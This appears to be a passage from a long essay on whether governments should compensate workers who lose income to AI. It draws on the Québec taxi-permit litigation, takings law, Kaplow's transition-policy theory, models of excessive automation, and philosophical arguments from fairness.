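From 1973 to 2020, anyone running a taxi in Québec needed an owner's permit, and the government limited the number of permits in each area. Trudel Johnston & Lespérance's *Demande d'autorisation d'appel* (2026), the permit holders' request to appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada, gives their account. Most holders were first-generation immigrants, and the permit was often their main asset. They could sell or mortgage permits issued before November 2000, or leave them to their children. Some 27 per cent of owners did not drive and lived partly on rent from a permit. Just before Uber arrived in October 2014, the average permit was worth C$160,861, and all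 permits together were worth about C$1.2 billion.

Uber at first operated illegally. In September 2016 the government legalised its service through a pilot project, and in October 2019 the legislature passed a law that ended the old permit system. Owners could no longer sell their permits from that day, and the permits ceased to exist a year later. The government voluntarily paid the holders more than $873 million by March 2026, including the refund of purchase prices announced in Gouvernement du Québec's *Projet de loi no 17* (2019).

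Dama Metellus, a taxi owner and driver, brought a class action in 2016. It relied on article 952 of Québec's Civil Code, under which owners can be forced to give up property only for a public purpose and with just compensation paid beforehand. Québec courts also recognise disguised expropriation, where a rule deprives owners of every reasonable use of their property without a formal transfer of ownership. Most earlier examples involved strict municipal zoning.

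In June 2024 Judge Silvana Conte held that the 2019 law was a disguised expropriation. She valued the permits as of September 2016, when the pilot project started, and subtracted the government's earlier payments and the value of equipment. The province therefore had to pay $143,873,463 plus interest. Trudel Johnston & Lespérance's *Loss of value of taxi permits* puts the award at more than $219 million, presumably including interest. Metellus had asked for $308.9 million, based on values in 2014, before Uber lowered permit prices. More than half of the claim therefore depended on the valuation date, and Denise's own figure also depends on the date chosen.

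The Court of Appeal reversed the judgment in March 2026. Langlois' *Taxi-owner permits* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out its three reasons:

- The permit was not property that the government could expropriate. The law regulated permits so closely that holders lacked the traditional rights of an owner, and what they had was closer to a privilege granted by the state.
- Even if the permit was property, the holders had not lost every reasonable use of it. They could still run a taxi business. What they had lost was a monopoly, and with it the permit's resale value.
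- The government gained nothing from the abolition. For land, Québec courts presume that an expropriating authority or the public benefits, but owners of other kinds of property have to prove it.

A state that ends a monopoly without appropriating its substance or its proceeds, the judges wrote, "does not expropriate. It governs."

The holders' lawyers dispute all three reasons, and they need to succeed on every one, because each is enough to defeat the claim. On property, they point out that both sides at trial accepted that a permit was property. They add that patents, farm quotas and fishing licences also exist only because of law. The appeal court's reasoning seems weakest to me here, because it did not explain how much regulation is too much.

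On remaining uses, the permit holders reply that after 2019 a former holder had no more right to run a taxi than anybody else. That is true, but the judges saw the permit as permission to drive passengers, which survived in another form, while the holders saw it as a share in a closed market, which did not survive. Anyone who accepts the judges' description has also accepted most of the American rulings.

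The most technical argument is over whether the state must benefit from the property. In *Annapolis Group v. Halifax* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada held that under the common law, which applies outside Québec, an owner must show both that the authority acquired some advantage from the property and that the owner lost all reasonable uses of it. The judges remarked that Québec's civil law had no equivalent to the first requirement. Metellus's lawyers say the Court of Appeal has now invented one, and that it makes claims for intangible property almost impossible because the state cannot acquire a permit it abolishes. They add that the government has collected hundreds of millions of dollars in levies on the new ride-hailing trade.

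The levies are a weaker argument for compensation than they first appear, because Québec's passengers went to Uber, and the province taxed their rides but did not take over the trade. In *Manitoba Fisheries v. The Queen*, the Supreme Court of Canada's leading case from 1978, the government gained the trade itself. Manitoba Fisheries had spent decades buying freshwater fish in the province and selling it abroad. A federal law then gave the export trade to a new state-owned corporation, which took over the company's customers and left its business worthless. The Court held that the company's goodwill was property and that the government had acquired it and owed compensation.

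Metellus asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal on 25 May 2026, according to the court's page for the case, *Dama Metellus v. Attorney General of Quebec* (2026). In late September 2026 the holders' lawyers still listed the request as undecided, and no ruling seems to have been reported since. If the court takes the case and restores the award, Canadians would have a much stronger claim to compensation when a government abolishes their quotas or transferable permits. Denise's counterparts in Québec would gain little, because they have nothing they can sell or mortgage.

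Even if they won, Canadian owners would have less protection than the American constitution gives people who prove a taking, because a Canadian legislature can refuse compensation if its statute says so clearly enough. The day before the 2019 law passed, Québec's minister proposed an amendment that would have blocked claims like Metellus's, and then withdrew it.

### Opening a licensed profession to AI

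Doctors have a better case than translators because an act of government could cause their loss. Suppose Wisconsin passes a law allowing approved AI systems to diagnose patients from X-rays without a doctor's signature. Hospitals switch within two years, and a 45-year-old radiologist's income falls from $500,000 to $200,000.

The radiologist owns a medical licence, and the state cannot revoke it without a good reason and a fair procedure. The new law leaves the licence in place but removes the ban that kept others from doing the same work. The radiologist had no property right in that ban. State officials enforced it, supposedly for the benefit of patients, and the radiologist could not sell or lease it as a taxi owner could lease a medallion. Under the taxi rulings, the claim for compensation probably fails.

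If a judge did apply *Penn Central*, the radiologist's 60 per cent fall in income would be smaller than losses that courts have left uncompensated. The expectations factor favours the radiologist more than it favoured Denise, because Wisconsin required years of medical training before the radiologist could do the work, which can naturally be read as one side of a bargain. But the legislature never promised that the work reserved for doctors would stay the same, and the boundaries of medical work have moved many times. More than half the states now let nurse practitioners diagnose and prescribe without a doctor's supervision, and they did not pay doctors for the lost business.

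States have also barred practising doctors from medicine. Frank Dent had practised in West Virginia for about five years when the state began to require doctors to hold a diploma from a college it considered reputable, have long experience or pass an examination. The state board rejected his diploma, and a court convicted him for continuing to practise. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). If a state may end a doctor's practice to raise standards without paying him, it is hard to see why it must pay him when it lets him keep practising but admits a competitor.

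The radiologist would have a stronger claim if Wisconsin barred people from reading X-rays and gave all the work to a system that the state ran and charged for. The case would then resemble *Manitoba Fisheries*. The government would have taken over the radiologist's practice, including its hospital contracts and reputation, and a claim for that goodwill would be strong in Canada and at least arguable in the United States. A signed promise would also help. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the federal government had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress later withdrew it. The Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. A state that recruited radiologists to rural hospitals with a written guarantee of exclusive work could face the same liability, though licensing statutes rarely contain such guarantees.

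The same is true of Denise's court work. Under the failed Wisconsin bill, she would have kept any certificate she held, and the county had never been required to call her.

### The best case for the workers

The strongest argument for payment is that the state required people to spend years and a great deal of money to enter the profession, and made it a crime for anyone else to do the work. They planned their lives around that protection, and banks lent against it. When the legislature opens the work to machines, millions of patients gain a little each and a few thousand professionals bear the loss. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court said the takings clause was meant to stop the government from making some people alone bear burdens that the public as a whole should bear. The law professor Charles Reich argued in "The New Property" (1964) that licences and other benefits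 from the state had become as important to people's security as land once was, and deserved comparable protection. Even the judgment against Dent compared the right to continue in a profession to real and personal property, and held that a state could not remove it arbitrarily.

The argument proves that the loss is real and that the state helped cause it, but it fails as a claim of legal right because it has no limit. Tariffs, farm subsidies, tax deductions and zoning rules also raise the value of some people's investments, and people borrow and train in reliance on them. If the state had to pay compensation for every repeal, a legislature could hardly correct a mistake, and the most valuable privileges would cost the most to remove. Justice Holmes accepted in *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922) that a rule may go "too far" and become a taking, but he also wrote that government "hardly could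 go on" if it had to pay for every fall in value that its laws caused.

If the aim is to protect workers from AI, the argument also helps the wrong people. It is strongest for doctors, who have a licence and a high income, weaker for Denise, and does not help the young graduate who never found a first job. They may all still have a moral claim based on reliance, which does not require owning anything.

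None of these rulings forbids a government to pay. In Milwaukee, Chicago and Québec, the judges decided only that the constitution or the Civil Code did not require it, and the Québec court left in place the $873 million that the province had already chosen to spend. New York City won in court but still paid to reduce its medallion owners' debts. Legislatures likewise decide whether translators and radiologists receive anything.

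## What a promise of payment does to people's choices

Courts leave legislatures free to pay Denise, but the promise of a payment can affect people who never receive one. A 19-year-old choosing a degree, a translator deciding whether to retrain and an agency deciding how much work to give software may act differently if they expect the government to cover the loss. Lawyers and economists have studied this effect since the 1970s in a field called legal transitions theory, which includes Kaplow's idea of transition policy. Most of their examples involve companies, land and taxes, so their conclusions need testing before anyone applies them to skills.

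### From tax-free bonds to a general theory

Lawyers once broadly agreed that new laws should apply only to the future. They also thought that people who had acted on a legal incentive, such as a tax break, deserved some protection when Congress withdrew it. *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance* (Hasen, 2010) describes how the law professor Michael Graetz overturned this view in a 1977 article on tax reform.

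Graetz's main example was the interest on American municipal bonds, which is free of federal income tax. If an investor buys a thirty-year bond and Congress repeals the exemption a year later, the investor loses nearly all of the tax advantage, even though the repeal applies only to future interest. Since almost any new rule for the future changes the value of past investments, Graetz thought the line between retroactive and prospective laws was largely arbitrary. He also noted that relief reaches only some of the losers. If Congress ends a tax break for buying machinery, it may protect firms that have already bought machines, but it is unlikely to protect the manufacturers who built factories to make those machines.

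He thought the argument from reliance was circular. People expect relief if the government usually gives it and not if it usually refuses, so the government cannot use their expectations to decide which policy it should adopt. Investors can also allow for the chance of a repeal, as they do for the chance of a recession, by paying less for the bond.

In 1986 Kaplow developed this into a general argument, which began by comparing risk from governments with risk from markets. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) uses the decision to go to medical school as an example. The return depends on tax rates, licensing rules, Medicare payments, research budgets, drug patents, immigration law and malpractice law, as well as on changes in medicine itself. If a doctor's income falls by $50,000, her loss is the same whether Medicare cut its fees or a new drug made her operations unnecessary. Governments do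 not usually compensate doctors for losses caused by a new drug, and Kaplow saw no reason to treat losses from a Medicare cut differently.

He then argued that relief makes people ignore risks they should weigh. Owners who bear the cost of floods build less on land that often floods. If the government pays for the damage, they benefit from the site in dry years without bearing the losses in wet ones, so they build too much there. Similarly, a company will make too much of a potentially dangerous product if it expects compensation should regulators ban it.

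Hasen objects that this treats legal change too much like natural or market change. A legislature that enacts a tax break wants people to act on it, whereas nobody promises the owner of a riverside house that it won't flood. The objection could support compensating the radiologist, who trained for years because the state required it. It offers little support for compensating Denise, because competition caused most of her loss. If Kaplow is right about floods, paying her could encourage students to keep training for work that machines are about to take over.

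Kaplow thought partial relief would also distort choices. Suppose the best private policy covers half of a loss, because full cover would make customers careless. If the government pays for half of every loss, people will still buy some private insurance for the other half. They will end up with too much cover and take too many risks, because neither they nor their insurers pay the government's share of the extra losses. *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* (Kaplow 1989, published as an article in 1992) sets out the argument formally and finds that the best amount of relief is zero, even when insurers cannot observe how much risk their customers take. That result assumes people can buy insurance at a fair price.

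### Choosing between two trades

Suppose a student can train for one of two trades at the same cost. Trade A has a 60% chance of paying $100,000 a year and a 40% chance of paying only $20,000 because machines take over most of the work, so it pays $68,000 on average. Trade B always pays $75,000. If pay reflects what the work is worth, trade B is the better choice by $7,000 a year.

If the government promises to cover the whole loss in trade A out of general taxation, the student can count on $100,000 and will choose A. She gains $25,000 compared with trade B, but a 40% chance of having to cover an $80,000 loss costs taxpayers $32,000 on average, so the country is on average $7,000 worse off.

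Smaller promises do less harm. If relief covers a share g of the loss, then in thousands of dollars

average pay in trade A = 68 + 32g

which reaches 75 when g is 7/32, or about 22 per cent. Below that level, a student who cares only about average pay still chooses trade B. Economists call such a person risk-neutral.

The government could instead charge every member of trade A a premium of $32,000 and cover the whole loss. Members who kept their work would pay $32,000 and those who lost it would receive a net $48,000, so all of them would end up with $68,000. The student would compare a guaranteed $68,000 in A with a guaranteed $75,000 in B and choose B.

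Most people are not risk-neutral. Suppose trade B pays only $65,000, so that A is better on average. A cautious student may still avoid A because she cannot face a 40 per cent chance of living on $20,000. One common way to describe caution is to assume that each doubling of pay is worth the same to her, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. She would then value trade A as highly as a certain income of

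100^0.6 × 20^0.4 = 52.5

thousand dollars and choose B, which is a mistake on average. Insurance with a fair premium would turn A into a certain $68,000 and lead her to choose it.

| Arrangement for trade A | Value to a risk-neutral student | Value to a cautious student |
|---|---|---|
| No relief | $68,000 | $52,500 |
| Taxpayers cover a fifth of the loss | $74,400 | $66,500 |
| Taxpayers cover half of the loss | $84,000 | $81,500 |
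| Taxpayers cover the whole loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Full cover with a $32,000 premium | $68,000 | $68,000 |

With the premium, both students value trade A at what it is worth on average, so both choose correctly whatever trade B pays. In this example, relief for a fifth of the loss also leads both to choose correctly, since they prefer B when it pays $75,000 and A when it pays $65,000. This suggests a small tax-funded payment may improve choices when people have no insurance. But the right amount depends on the figures. If trade B paid $69,000, a risk-neutral student would choose wrongly if relief covered more than 3 per cent of the loss.

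### Why nobody sells insurance for a skill

Kaplow's advice to leave risk to the market suits large companies, whose shareholders can spread their money over many firms. Denise cannot spread her career over many professions. She can reduce her risk by saving, marrying someone in a different line of work or choosing a broad education over a specialised one. But if cautious students avoid narrow skills, the country will have too few people who understand both American and Spanish mortgages.

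According to Masur and Nash's *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* (2010), Lawrence Blume and Daniel Rubinfeld made a similar argument about land. They argued that owners invest too little in their property without private insurance against government takings, and that compensation may therefore be justified.

Masur and Nash did not think moral hazard was the reason firms cannot buy insurance against changes in the law. An insurer could promise a firm a fixed sum, such as $10 million if Congress taxes carbon. The firm would receive the money whatever it did next, so it would still gain from switching to cleaner products.

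They also doubted that the gap came from adverse selection or from the risk that one new rule could hit many customers at once, as a hurricane does. Adverse selection occurs when people at high risk buy the most insurance and the insurer cannot tell who they are, so it raises prices until low-risk customers leave. But insurers and firms both have access to most information about proposed federal regulations. To limit its losses from any one rule, an insurer could cover one chemical in California and a different one in New York, leaving other insurers to cover the rest.

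The main obstacle, in their view, is setting a price. Car insurers know what to charge a married man of 27 with a family car because they have records of many similar drivers. Federal agencies issue roughly a thousand rules a year, but the rules in any one field rarely change. Knowing that the Environmental Protection Agency regulated carbon monoxide in the 1970s does not help an insurer predict what the agency will do about carbon dioxide.

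Insurance for skills is at least as hard to price. Few occupations have lost their market within a few years, and what happened to typesetters is a poor guide to what will happen to translators. Suppose Denise had asked an insurer in 2015 for a policy that would pay $372,000, her lost earnings, if machines halved her rate within ten years or so. Ignoring interest and expenses, a fair price would have been $18,600 if the chance was 5 per cent and $148,800 if it was 40 per cent. The insurer would have had little basis for choosing between those figures, though it could have gone bankrupt if it charged too little and would have had no customers if it charged too much.

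The obstacles that Masur and Nash dismissed are also more serious for skills. Denise decides how many hours she works, and an insurer could not easily tell whether her income had fallen because clients had left or because she had turned them away. It could avoid this problem by paying a fixed sum whenever the average rate for legal translation fell by half, whatever happened to her own income. Kaplow similarly suggested basing flood payments on how high the water rose, so that owners would still gain by protecting their houses. But the insurer would need a reliable index of translators' rates, which freelancers negotiate privately.

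Adverse selection would also be a problem, because a translator knows better than any insurer how much of her work is routine. If a thousand members of trade A each paid a $32,000 premium, their fund would hold $32 million, but it would owe $80 million if machines took over the whole trade in the first year. A private insurer would have to pool trades that are automated at different times, and AI makes such trades harder to find because it could affect translators, bookkeepers and programmers within a few years of each other. A government could borrow to cover the shortfall and repay it over decades.

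Kaplow accepted that markets can fail to provide insurance and that many people underestimate rare dangers. He thought compulsory insurance could help in such cases, as long as customers paid premiums that reflected the risks they took. He described ordinary government relief as compulsory insurance for which the insured pay nothing. The lack of a market for skill insurance therefore weakens his case against protecting translators, but his objection to schemes funded entirely by taxpayers still applies.

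A government would have to guess the same probabilities as a private insurer. It could correct its premiums as evidence arrived, but until then students would respond to the wrong price. It would also be hard in practice to decide who collects the premium and from whom, but that question belongs with how to fund a scheme.

### Payments that nobody expected

Denise finished her master's degree at 25, in about 2006. By then, no government had promised to pay translators who lost work to machines, so a payment in 2026 cannot have influenced her decision to train. This is the strongest economic argument for helping people like her. It removes Kaplow's main objection, though only for choices already made.

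Kaplow's reply was that people learn from what governments do. A government may say it won't pay to rebuild houses on flood plains, then pay after each flood because it will not leave families homeless. After a few floods, owners will ignore what it says and build. If a legislature compensated translators in 2027, radiographers and accountants would have a reason to expect the same.

The usual remedy is a cut-off date, with no compensation for skills acquired after it. This lets a legislature pay people who trained without knowing the risk, while not encouraging others to take that risk now. But if the cut-off is the day the law takes effect, people can enrol in courses while the legislature is still debating. Tax legislators sometimes deal with a similar problem by applying a change from the day they announced it. A much earlier date, such as 2016, would prevent a rush to enrol, but it would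 exclude people who trained when few experts expected machines to translate contracts well. The young graduate who has just finished the same degree as Denise is a borderline case, since she probably enrolled after ChatGPT appeared.

A cut-off date also works only if people believe it. Suppose a student considering trade A knows that she has missed the date, but thinks there is a probability p that a later legislature will pay her in full anyway. Trade A is then worth an average of 68 + 32p thousand dollars to her, so she will wrongly choose it over a guaranteed $75,000 if p is more than about 22 per cent. One generous scheme could easily raise her estimate above that. Offering newcomers insurance that they pay for themselves might make the date more credible, because later legislatures would face less pressure to compensate them.

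The date affects only the choice to train. Denise still has to decide whether to retrain, how many hours to work and which jobs to accept, and the form of payment affects each choice. If the government made up her full lost earnings every year, each extra dollar she earned would reduce her payment by a dollar, and she would gain nothing from moving to a better-paid job. A fixed sum, such as the $45,000 of her training costs that she has not recovered, would be hers whatever she did next. Wage insurance falls between the two because it covers only part of the gap in pay. Researchers have measured its effect on job search among workers displaced by trade.

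In Kaplow's model, relief does not distort how much people invest if everyone receives the same sum regardless of their loss. A flat $20,000 for each translator would therefore give nobody a reason to take a longer or more expensive course to claim more. It could still draw people into translation, so even a flat payment would need a cut-off date for eligibility.

### How far students respond to forecasts

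The harm from a promise depends on how many people change their plans because of it. Students respond to the job market. American bachelor's degrees in computer science fell from about 59,000 in 2004 to 38,000 in 2009, after the dot-com crash. The economists Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen found in 2004 that enrolment in engineering was remarkably sensitive to career prospects. But when Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar gave students at New York University accurate information about graduates' earnings, the students revised their expectations sensibly, yet personal taste remained the main influence on what they planned to study.

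There is little direct evidence on how students respond to forecasts about AI, and they have good reason to be sceptical of them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In 2025 American radiology programmes offered a record number of training posts. A student who believed Hinton would have missed one of the best-paid jobs in medicine. The payroll data show falling employment among young people in jobs exposed to AI, which is probably a more persuasive warning than any prediction.

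Suppose 10,000 students choose between trade A and trade B at $75,000. Without relief, 2,000 choose A because they like the work. Full tax-funded relief draws in another 500. Some of them were nearly indifferent, so their move costs the country almost nothing. Others disliked trade A so much that only the promise of $100,000 could persuade them, and each of their moves wastes almost $32,000 a year. If tastes are evenly spread, the 500 moves waste an average of $16,000 each, or $8 million a year in total.

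Taxpayers would pay an average of $80 million a year for this scheme, of which $72 million would be a transfer to people in trade A and $8 million would be wasted. If relief drew in 5,000 students instead of 500, the waste would rise to $80 million. Whether a promise would do serious harm therefore depends on how strongly students respond, which nobody can yet predict with confidence.

### Employers who automate too fast

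Kaplow's case against relief assumes that the change causing the loss was desirable. He noted that if the legislature had passed a bad law, relief that softened its effects might do good. The equivalent assumption for AI is that employers adopt it at the right speed. If they automate too fast because they ignore some of the costs, pay for a skill falls below what the skill is worth, and students who avoid learning it because of the low pay may be making a mistake.

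*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which this happens. Identical firms in one industry each choose what share of their tasks to give to AI. A firm saves the difference between a worker's wage and the cost of AI, but each further task is harder to automate. Displaced workers recover only part of their lost income, so they buy less of the industry's product. The firm that automated keeps the whole saving, while all the firms share the lost sales equally.

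Take a wage of 100 and an AI cost of 30, so that a firm saves 70 on each automated task. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's product and recover 30 per cent of their lost pay. Each displaced worker therefore spends 35 less. If there are ten firms, the one that made the decision loses only 3.5 of that. In symbols,

share each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

share that would be best for all firms together = (s − ℓ) / k

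where s is the saving per task, ℓ is the spending lost per task, N is the number of firms and k measures how quickly automation becomes harder. If k is 100, each firm automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks, although the firms would make the most profit together at 35 per cent. With a very large number of firms, each automates 70 per cent, exactly twice the best rate.

The firms suffer as well as their workers. At 35 per cent automation, profit per task is about 6.1 higher than with no automation, but at 66.5 per cent it is only 1.2 higher. A firm cannot avoid this by automating less, because it would still lose sales when its rivals automated and would give up its own savings. An agreement among the firms would break down for the same reason. A monopolist would not have the problem, since it would bear all of the lost sales itself.

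Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas used the model to compare policies. A tax on profits changes how much a firm keeps but not which decision earns the most, so automation stays the same. A universal basic income, paid equally to everyone, doesn't change automation either. Giving workers shares in their firms narrows the gap, but only a tax on each automated task closes it. In the example with ten firms, the right tax is 31.5, the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals.

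Here, payments to displaced workers would make automation less damaging but would not slow it. If the payments raised the share of lost income that workers recovered from 30 to 65 per cent, each displaced worker would cut spending by 17.5 instead of 35. Firms would automate slightly more of their tasks, 68.3 per cent, but the best rate for all firms together would rise to 52.5 per cent, halving the gap between the actual and the best rate.

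The model is a poor basis for setting a tax because its results depend on where spending goes. In the basic version, firms' owners spend nothing on the industry's product, and the model leaves out what happens to the money they save. In a real economy, the owners would buy or invest in something else and so create work for other people. A central bank could also cut interest rates if total spending fell.

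Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested a version in which owners spend some of their profits in the industry, and the gap narrowed but usually remained. They argue that the problem would be larger in a model with several industries, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in the others, but they did not build such a model. They also acknowledge that their measure of welfare counts money and misses some of the benefit of more output at lower prices.

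They say that profits falling during mass layoffs would support their theory, but they accept that displacement has not reached the necessary scale. White-collar job losses in late 2026 are still well short of it.

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi showed that automation can be excessive even without lost sales, when displaced workers move slowly to new jobs and cannot borrow enough to support themselves in the meantime. Firms ignore this hardship, so even a single firm with no competitors automates too fast. Denise, for example, could not easily get a loan based on a career she has not started. This gives an economic reason for paying displaced workers, or lending to them, while they retrain.

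Levy Yeyati attributes the problem to a shortage of retraining places. In his simulation, a worker displaced at the busiest point of the slower transition loses the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings. She also lengthens the queue for retraining, which causes other people to lose a further 1.29 years. The employer who displaced her has no reason to consider the loss to others. Five years later, as the wave of displacement passes, that loss has fallen to 0.46 years.

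In the simulation, cutting the main phase of adoption to less than a third of its length would be worth these costs only if AI eventually raised labour productivity by at least 7.2 per cent from its starting level. Levy Yeyati compares this with estimates based on OECD work that range from about 4 to 9 per cent, so faster adoption could produce either a gain or a loss. The threshold falls to 3.8 per cent if AI eventually takes over a quarter of all tasks and rises to 9.9 per cent if it takes over 45 per cent. Nobody has yet measured the capacity of the whole retraining system, so he assumed a range of values for it.

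Doubling training capacity would reduce the loss each displaced worker imposes on others from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31. More training places could therefore achieve much of what slower adoption of AI would, without delaying its benefits. But colleges need time to recruit teachers and open courses, and a legislature that waits until a queue has formed will miss the time when extra places help most.

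Economists call the argument for slowing such changes optimal gradualism. Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo showed that when workers need time to adjust, spreading a technological or trade shock over more years can leave society better off. The argument depends on the difficulty of adjusting being temporary. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles reached a similar conclusion about robots. In their model, the best tax on robots falls to zero as older workers retire and young people choose occupations knowing what robots can do. Like a cut-off date, the tax protects people who chose their occupations before they could have known what robots would be able to do.

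Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, conclude that governments should subsidise AI at first and tax it only once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones. In their model, the government wants to narrow the gap in living standards between cognitive and manual workers without giving the better-paid cognitive workers a reason to work less. AI helps at first by reducing the cognitive workers' advantage. But they assume that nobody can change their skills, so the model can't be used to predict whether students would choose different skills or how long displaced workers would take to retrain.

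Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that if only one country taxes automation, firms may avoid the tax by moving the automated work abroad. Translation would be especially hard to tax, because Denise's agencies could send a contract to a server in another country and receive the English text within seconds.

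## Arguments from fairness

Most people who want to compensate Denise do so because they think it is unfair for her to bear a large loss from a change that benefits so many others, rather than because of incentives. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have offered several reasons for thinking it unfair, and these reasons imply very different amounts of compensation.

### The cost of leaving people unpaid

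In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), the law professor Frank Michelman compared two costs to develop a rule for when a government should compensate people who lose from its projects, such as owners of land in the path of a road.

- Demoralization costs are the harm done by not paying. They include the distress of losers and their sympathisers when they learn that they will get nothing. They also include the output a country loses when these people, and others who fear the same treatment, work or invest less.
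- Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources needed to decide who should receive what. They include the cost of handling similar claims that officials could not easily tell apart. They do not include the payments themselves, which only move money from one person to another.

The government should pay when demoralization costs exceed settlement costs. If both exceed the project's net benefits, the government should drop the project.

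Michelman limited the test to losses from deliberate public decisions. He reasoned that people can tolerate and insure against random misfortune, but keep worrying if a majority can single them out. Strictly, the test would therefore cover Denise only if Wisconsin had passed its bill on AI interpreting. The test can also apply to things other than land. Fischel (1996), in *The Political Economy of Just Compensation*, applied it to the military draft, in which a government takes people's labour.

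Suppose a legislator decides whether to compensate workers by comparing the cost of settling their claims with the output lost if nobody is paid. Three million office workers have similar claims, and establishing each person's lost earnings costs $5,000 in accountants' fees and hearings, or $15 billion in all. If nobody is paid, a million other workers become wary of specialising, and each produces $500 a year less for twenty years. Discounted at 3 per cent, that loss is about $7.4 billion, so by this test the government should not pay. But if it paid a standard sum to anyone with a diploma and a tax return showing a fall in income, each claim might cost $200 to settle, or $600 million in all. The government should then pay, provided the standard sum reassured people about as well as payments based on each person's lost earnings.

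These figures are invented, and the lost output would be very hard to estimate. Michelman thought officials could not ask people how demoralized they would be, because people would not know and would have a reason to exaggerate. The test also seems to favor professions that complain loudly over those that suffer quietly. An official could even avoid demoralizing the public by keeping a refusal to compensate out of the news. Michelman's example was the owner of a remote hunting camp who has to close it after the government bans travel across the surrounding wilderness. Few people would hear of the case, but Michelman thought fairness clearly required payment.

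For this reason he added a test of fairness adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. Refusing compensation is fair if the loser, considering her whole life and everyone in a similar position, could see that a general practice of refusing leaves people like her at less risk than a general practice of paying. Denise would have reason to reject full compensation for every obsolete skill, since the expense would block many changes that benefit her. She would also have reason to reject a practice of paying nothing, because her loss is large and she has only twenty years to recover from it. She would probably accept a practice of modest payments that officials can settle cheaply.

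### Encouragement by the state

Governments have urged people to acquire skills, lent them money for training and, in some professions, required it by law. In 2016, for example, President Obama asked Congress for $4 billion to expand computer science teaching in schools. People made costly commitments because of this encouragement. If those who encourage such commitments should share the loss when the commitments fail, the government owes something to the people it encouraged.

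The law professor Joseph Singer developed a related argument from the closure of a steel plant. *The Reliance Interest in Property Revisited* (Singer, 2011) describes how U.S. Steel decided to close its plant in Youngstown, Ohio, and refused to consider selling it to the workers' union. The union asked a court to order a sale at market value. The trial judge remarked that the long relationship between the company and the town seemed to have created a property right, but he found no precedent for one, and the appeal court agreed. In 1988 Singer argued that the judge could have recognised such a right. He later called his argument "more utopian than realistic".

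Even if Singer had persuaded the courts, Denise would have gained little. The Youngstown workers had relied on one company for decades, and they wanted a chance to buy its plant, not a payment from taxpayers. Denise relied on a market rather than a single company, and courts have not accepted reliance as a ground for payment in cases like hers, so her claim has to be moral rather than legal.

The philosopher Robert Goodin gives that moral claim a firmer basis in an essay in *Compensatory Justice* (Chapman, 1991). He argues that people should be able to plan their lives and that they reasonably expect settled conditions to continue. When something upsets those conditions, he says, prompt and certain compensation lets people carry on. But he excludes risky ventures. Governments guarantee bank deposits but not share prices, because people have good reason to count only on the deposits.

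A career looks more like a share, which can lose value, than a bank deposit. Officials who recommend a course do not promise that it will lead to well-paid work for forty years, and most students know this. The officials' encouragement therefore cannot justify paying Denise the whole $372,000 she might have earned.

Governments may have reason to share the loss when they financed workers' training as well as encouraging it. The US government is the main lender to American students, and its terms leave nearly all the risk with them. A bank that finances a restaurant usually loses money if the restaurant fails, whereas former students can seldom clear their loans through bankruptcy. A government that lends $90,000 for a course could reasonably bear part of the cost if the occupation collapses.

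Contract law is a guide to how much compensation to pay. Courts sometimes award a person what she spent in reliance on a promise, not the profit she hoped to make from it. By analogy, Denise would receive her unrecovered training costs of $45,000, or perhaps only part of them, since nobody promised her anything. The radiologist has a stronger claim to full repayment of unrecovered training costs, because the state required years of training.

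### Winners who could pay and winners who must

In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge changes that help some people and hurt others. By their standard, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

About $59,200 of Denise's old income came from agencies. If the agencies pass on the whole saving from her lower rate, clients who buy the same number of words now pay $29,600 a year less. Denise loses less than that, $25,000 a year, because she handles more words than before. Most of the clients' gain is therefore income she has lost. They could give her $25,000 a year and keep $4,600, so the change passes the test if the software costs less than $4,600 a year.

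Goodin notes that the economists did not insist on payment, because it would have preserved the existing distribution of wealth, however unfair. Many people find this unsatisfactory, since Denise is no better off if the clients could have paid her but kept the money. In an essay for Econlib, Anthony de Jasay objects that nothing entitles us to treat a $100 cost to one person as exactly offset by a $100 benefit to another. Denise may need the $25,000 more than a bank needs the $29,600 it saves on its contracts.

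Actually compensating workers would also provide evidence that the change is worthwhile. Michelman thought the surest sign of an efficient change is that everyone accepts it once the winners have promised to compensate the losers. He also cited the philosopher L. T. Hobhouse's view that a rational society would not rest the happiness of forty million people on the unavoidable misery of one.

The economist Steven Landsburg rejects the whole idea of compensation on his blog, The Big Questions (2016). He argues that every human action has winners and losers. If Archie takes Betty out for ice cream instead of taking Veronica to the cinema, Veronica and the cinema's owner both lose, but nobody thinks Archie owes them money. Boudreaux, in *Should Trade's 'Losers' be Compensated?*, argues that people displaced by trade have not lost anything they were entitled to. In his view, displacement is one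 of the drawbacks of taking part in a competitive economy, which also gives them cheap goods and customers.

This argument holds for ordinary competition. Denise took work from other translators when she started and paid them nothing. But people accept losses from competition because they expect to gain more than they lose over a lifetime. Hicks later suggested that if a society always chose efficient changes, nearly everyone would probably be better off after enough time. That is a good answer to someone who loses a client, but a 45-year-old who has lost more than a third of her income may not have enough time left to make up the loss.

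The argument still holds for large losses that people have little time to recover from. It helps more in deciding who should pay than how much they should pay. It supports charging the clients and software companies that gained from AI, rather than a cook who may never have needed a translation.

### Bad luck or a bad bet

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1981 that a fair society should distinguish two kinds of luck. Someone who loses money in a casino has had bad option luck, because she could foresee the risk and could have declined it. Someone born blind has had bad brute luck. He thought other people should help with the results of brute luck but need not cover a gambler's losses.

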